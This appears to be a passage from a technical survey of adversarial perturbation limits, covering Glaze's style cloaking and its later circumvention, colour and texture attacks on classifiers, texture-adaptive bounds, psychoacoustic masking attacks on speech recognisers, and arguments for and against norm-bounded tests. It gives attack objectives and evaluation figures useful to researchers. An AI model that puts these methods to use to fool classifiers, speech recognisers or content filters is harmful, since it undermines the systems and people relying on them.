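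### Glaze: altering artworks

Someone who wants to imitate an artist can fine-tune a text-to-image model on about 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that alters the pictures so that the model learns the wrong style.

Fawkes did poorly at this task, even with highly visible changes. A face recogniser keeps mostly what identifies a person, whereas a generative model has to be able to redraw the picture, so its representation also contains objects, positions and colours. Pushing all of that towards an unrelated picture wastes most of the budget. Glaze therefore uses a different kind of target. A style-transfer model Ω redraws the same artwork in another style T, such as an oil painting by Van Gogh, and Glaze minimises

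$$\big\|\varphi(\Omega(x, T)) - \varphi(x+\delta)\big\|_2^2 + \alpha \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,\, x+\delta) - p,\; 0\big).$$

Both pictures show the same subject, so their representations differ mainly in style, and the perturbation is used to change that style representation. The main tests used p = 0.05, which can't be compared directly with the LPIPS bounds of 0.25 to 1 in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues because they take a square root that the original measure leaves out. Ignoring the original's learned weights, 0.05 corresponds to about 0.22 on their scale.

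For each attempted imitation, artists saw four imitated pictures and four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. The table shows how many rated it successful or very successful.

| Model used for imitation | Artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | current | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion | historical | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega | current | 31.9% | 97.4% |
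| DALL·E-mega | historical | 29.8% | 96.8% |

The second model imitates poorly, so almost a third of the ratings marked unprotected art as protected. When an artist could alter only a quarter of the pictures online, 87.2% still considered the protection successful.

Over 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed also found the changes small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. This measures whether artists accept the changes rather than whether they notice them. An artist may see the change clearly and accept it in exchange for protection, and most of these artists were worried about AI imitation. Acceptance is arguably the right thing to measure for a tool of this kind, because the artist has to decide whether to publish the picture and may tolerate a faint texture that everyone can see.

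The protection has been less reliable. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that Glaze often failed even against imitators who did nothing to get around it. The most effective countermeasure was noisy upscaling, which adds noise to the protected picture and then uses a generative model to enlarge and clean it. With this method, the median success rate of imitation was 40%, compared with at most 10% in the original evaluation.

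The two figures measure different things. In the original evaluation, people judged whether an imitation had succeeded. In the later one, they compared an imitation made from protected art with one made from unprotected art, so 50% would mean the protection had no effect, and 40% is close to that. For a majority of artists, when imitators could choose the best of four methods, their results were indistinguishable from imitations of unprotected art.

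An artist also chooses the perturbation only once, before posting the picture, while imitators can keep a copy and try every countermeasure invented later. A larger budget might make the protection last longer, but it would make the picture look worse immediately, and nobody knows how much of the perturbation future countermeasures will be able to remove.

### Changing colour and texture

Fawkes and Glaze are still designed to make changes that people hardly see. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) allows large changes as long as the picture looks natural.

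One colour attack converts a photograph to greyscale and has a colourisation network recolour it, using a few coloured points as hints. The attack optimises the hints and their positions until a classifier outputs the chosen class. Because the network has learned to colour within the outlines of objects, the changes are smooth patches instead of noise. The hints come from areas where the network is confident about the colour, such as a grey road, to keep those areas realistic. The attack can still change the colour of an umbrella, which could be almost any colour.

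The texture attack resembles a representation-targeted attack. It picks a photograph of the target class that is close to the source in a network's feature space, then changes the source so that the correlations between its features match those of the photograph. These correlations describe textures but not where they occur in the picture.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw an altered and an unaltered picture for three seconds and picked the one they thought was realistic. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the altered one half the time. The table also shows how often the attacks still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression at quality 75.

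| Attack | Mean infinity norm | Altered picture chosen | Success after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient sign | 13 steps | about 50% | 12.7% |
| Iterative gradient sign, larger bound | 54 steps | 35.5% | – |
| Colour, most realistic version | 108 steps | 47.6% | 38.2% |
| Colour, fewer restrictions | 125 steps | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| Texture, most realistic version | 50 steps | 43.3% | 32.9% |
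| Texture, strongest version | 80 steps | 40.6% | 35.2% |

At around 50 steps, people accepted the texture change much more often than ordinary noise. Recolouring changed some pixel values by over 100 steps, but the result was still almost as convincing as an unaltered picture. Large, smooth changes also survive JPEG compression better than fine noise does.

Bhattad and colleagues report averages of 47.6% for the colour attack and 43.3% for the texture attack, but their own results show that these are for the best of four versions of each. The averages over all four are 45.3% and 41.9%. The test is also weak evidence of whether people could see the change. Even with the nearly invisible gradient-sign noise, workers chose the altered picture 75% of the time for one class, a kind of duck, and 27% of the time for photocopiers. This gap would be very odd if each altered picture had appeared beside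 its own original, so the workers were probably comparing different pictures in many trials and preferred the ducks. The result shows that a recoloured photograph can pass as an ordinary one, but anyone who has the original would see at once that an umbrella has changed colour.

### Following the texture, in pictures and in sound

A less drastic approach keeps the pixel bound but lets it vary. Since texture masks noise, the attacker can measure the local standard deviation σᵢ around each colour value and set

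$$\varepsilon_i = \min\big(\varepsilon_{\max},\; \max(\varepsilon_{\min},\; k\,\sigma_i)\big).$$

This brings back the box, with limits of xᵢ ± εᵢ, so ordinary clipping works and the bound is exact.

Suppose half of a photograph is sky, where neighbouring values vary by 1 step, and half is grass, where they vary by 30. If the limit is 1 step in the sky and 7 in the grass, the average is 4 steps. By the linear estimate, the attack then has the same effect as with a uniform bound of 4/255, provided the gradients are equal in size in both halves. Random noise at the limit raises the variation in the sky to only 1.4 steps, compared with 4.1 under the uniform bound.

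The local standard deviation is also high along the edge of a roof, so the rule would allow strong noise on the sky side, where people can see it. The rule has a more serious drawback for representation-targeted attacks, because each visual token depends heavily on its own block of the image. If the attacker can barely change the sky, its tokens will tend to keep representing sky. The model's description might then place the target object in front of the source's background, as in the mixed descriptions from Qwen3-VL. An attack that only has to change a class label doesn't have this problem, because it can use whichever part of the image the rule allows it to change most.

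Sound offers a close parallel. A loud tone makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, which is why music compression can discard them. To attack a speech recogniser, an attacker can cut a recording into short overlapping windows and calculate, for each window and frequency, the level θ below which the recording masks any added sound. The penalty then applies only to the part of the perturbation above that level:

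$$\lambda \sum_{k} \max\big(P_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\big),$$

where P_δ(k) is the perturbation's loudness at frequency k. A bound on the largest change to the waveform would treat a hiss in a pause the same as a hiss under a shout. The masking threshold separates the two, but it assumes that the listener hears the file as the attacker saved it. Loudspeakers and rooms change the balance of frequencies and may make the hidden sound audible.

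### Is invisibility the wrong requirement?

Every limit so far is based on the assumption that someone will look at the picture or listen to the recording. Some researchers, including Borji, doubt that this is the right assumption to start from. Salamati and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that similarity isn't always the attacker's goal.

Someone who wants to get a banned image past an automatic filter needs the filter to misclassify it and viewers to recognise it. Nobody compares the image with an original, so visible noise, a coloured border or a crop would work as well as a perturbation of 4/255, and an attacker will normally choose whichever is easiest. Research on tiny perturbations therefore measures a model's weakness under a restriction that this attacker doesn't have. The objection doesn't apply to Fawkes and Glaze, whose users publish their pictures for people to look at.

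The choice of limit also affects defences. Laidlaw and colleagues trained two classifiers on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one on infinity-norm perturbations and the other on perturbations within an LPIPS limit. They then attacked both with several kinds of perturbation, setting the bounds so that people noticed each kind about equally often. The table shows the share of images classified correctly.

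| Attack | Trained on infinity norm | Trained on LPIPS cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| Infinity norm | 55.7% | 45.0% |
| 2-norm | 3.7% | 37.7% |
| Slight bending of the image | 4.6% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| Lagrangian attack within an LPIPS cap | 0% | 2.4% |

The first classifier looks fairly robust until the attacker changes the type of perturbation. Training within the LPIPS cap protects against more types of perturbation, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by nine percentage points and doesn't stop the strongest attack.

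A third objection is that a perturbation with a small norm can change what a picture means. If a tumour on an X-ray is 5/255 brighter than the tissue around it, a perturbation of 8/255 can erase it. The correct diagnosis differs between the two images, but a model robust at 8/255 has to give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. Faint pencil marks on a scanned form can be erased in the same way. For pictures like these, robustness to larger perturbations means more errors, so the bound has to stay below the contrast of the faintest detail that matters.

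### What the norm is still good for

Defenders of the norm can concede most of this and still point to its practical advantages. Anyone can check an infinity-norm bound by subtracting one image from the other, and the result doesn't depend on a choice of network, learned weights, or survey participants. Two laboratories that report success at 4/255 on images of the same size have given the attacker the same freedom, which isn't true of two LPIPS budgets. Robustness is also much easier to prove over the box that an infinity-norm bound allows than over a region defined by another neural network.

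The norm also works as a minimum test. An attacker who can change a picture in any way can also change each pixel by at most 2/255, so a model that fails at 2/255 also fails against the freer attacker. A model that passes can still fail against other changes, as the bent and recoloured images show. The test is fair only if the right answer is the same for every image within the bound. This is nearly always true of ordinary photographs of dogs and cats at 2/255 or 4/255, but it isn't true of the X-ray.

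The right limit depends on the purpose of the test. The objections are good reasons not to call a model secure just because it passes a norm-bounded test. Such tests are still worth running, since a failure at a small bound is informative whether or not a real attacker would stay within it.

| Purpose | Suitable limit |
|---|---|
| Comparing attacks or models, or proving robustness | Infinity norm, at several values of ε |
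| Altering pictures that people will look at | A perceptual cap or a bound that follows the texture, checked with viewers |
| Claiming that people won't notice | A detection test on people, whatever the optimiser used |
| Training against unknown kinds of change | A perceptual cap, tested against several kinds of attack |
| Protecting a system whose inputs nobody inspects | Anything an attacker could submit, including visible changes |

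An attacker can also combine two limits by clipping the perturbation to a box of, say, ε = 8/255 after every step and adding an LPIPS penalty to the loss. The box keeps the result comparable with other work, and the penalty favours changes in places where they are harder to see. The attack may succeed less often than with the box alone, and reporting both success rates at the same ε would show how much the penalty reduces success.
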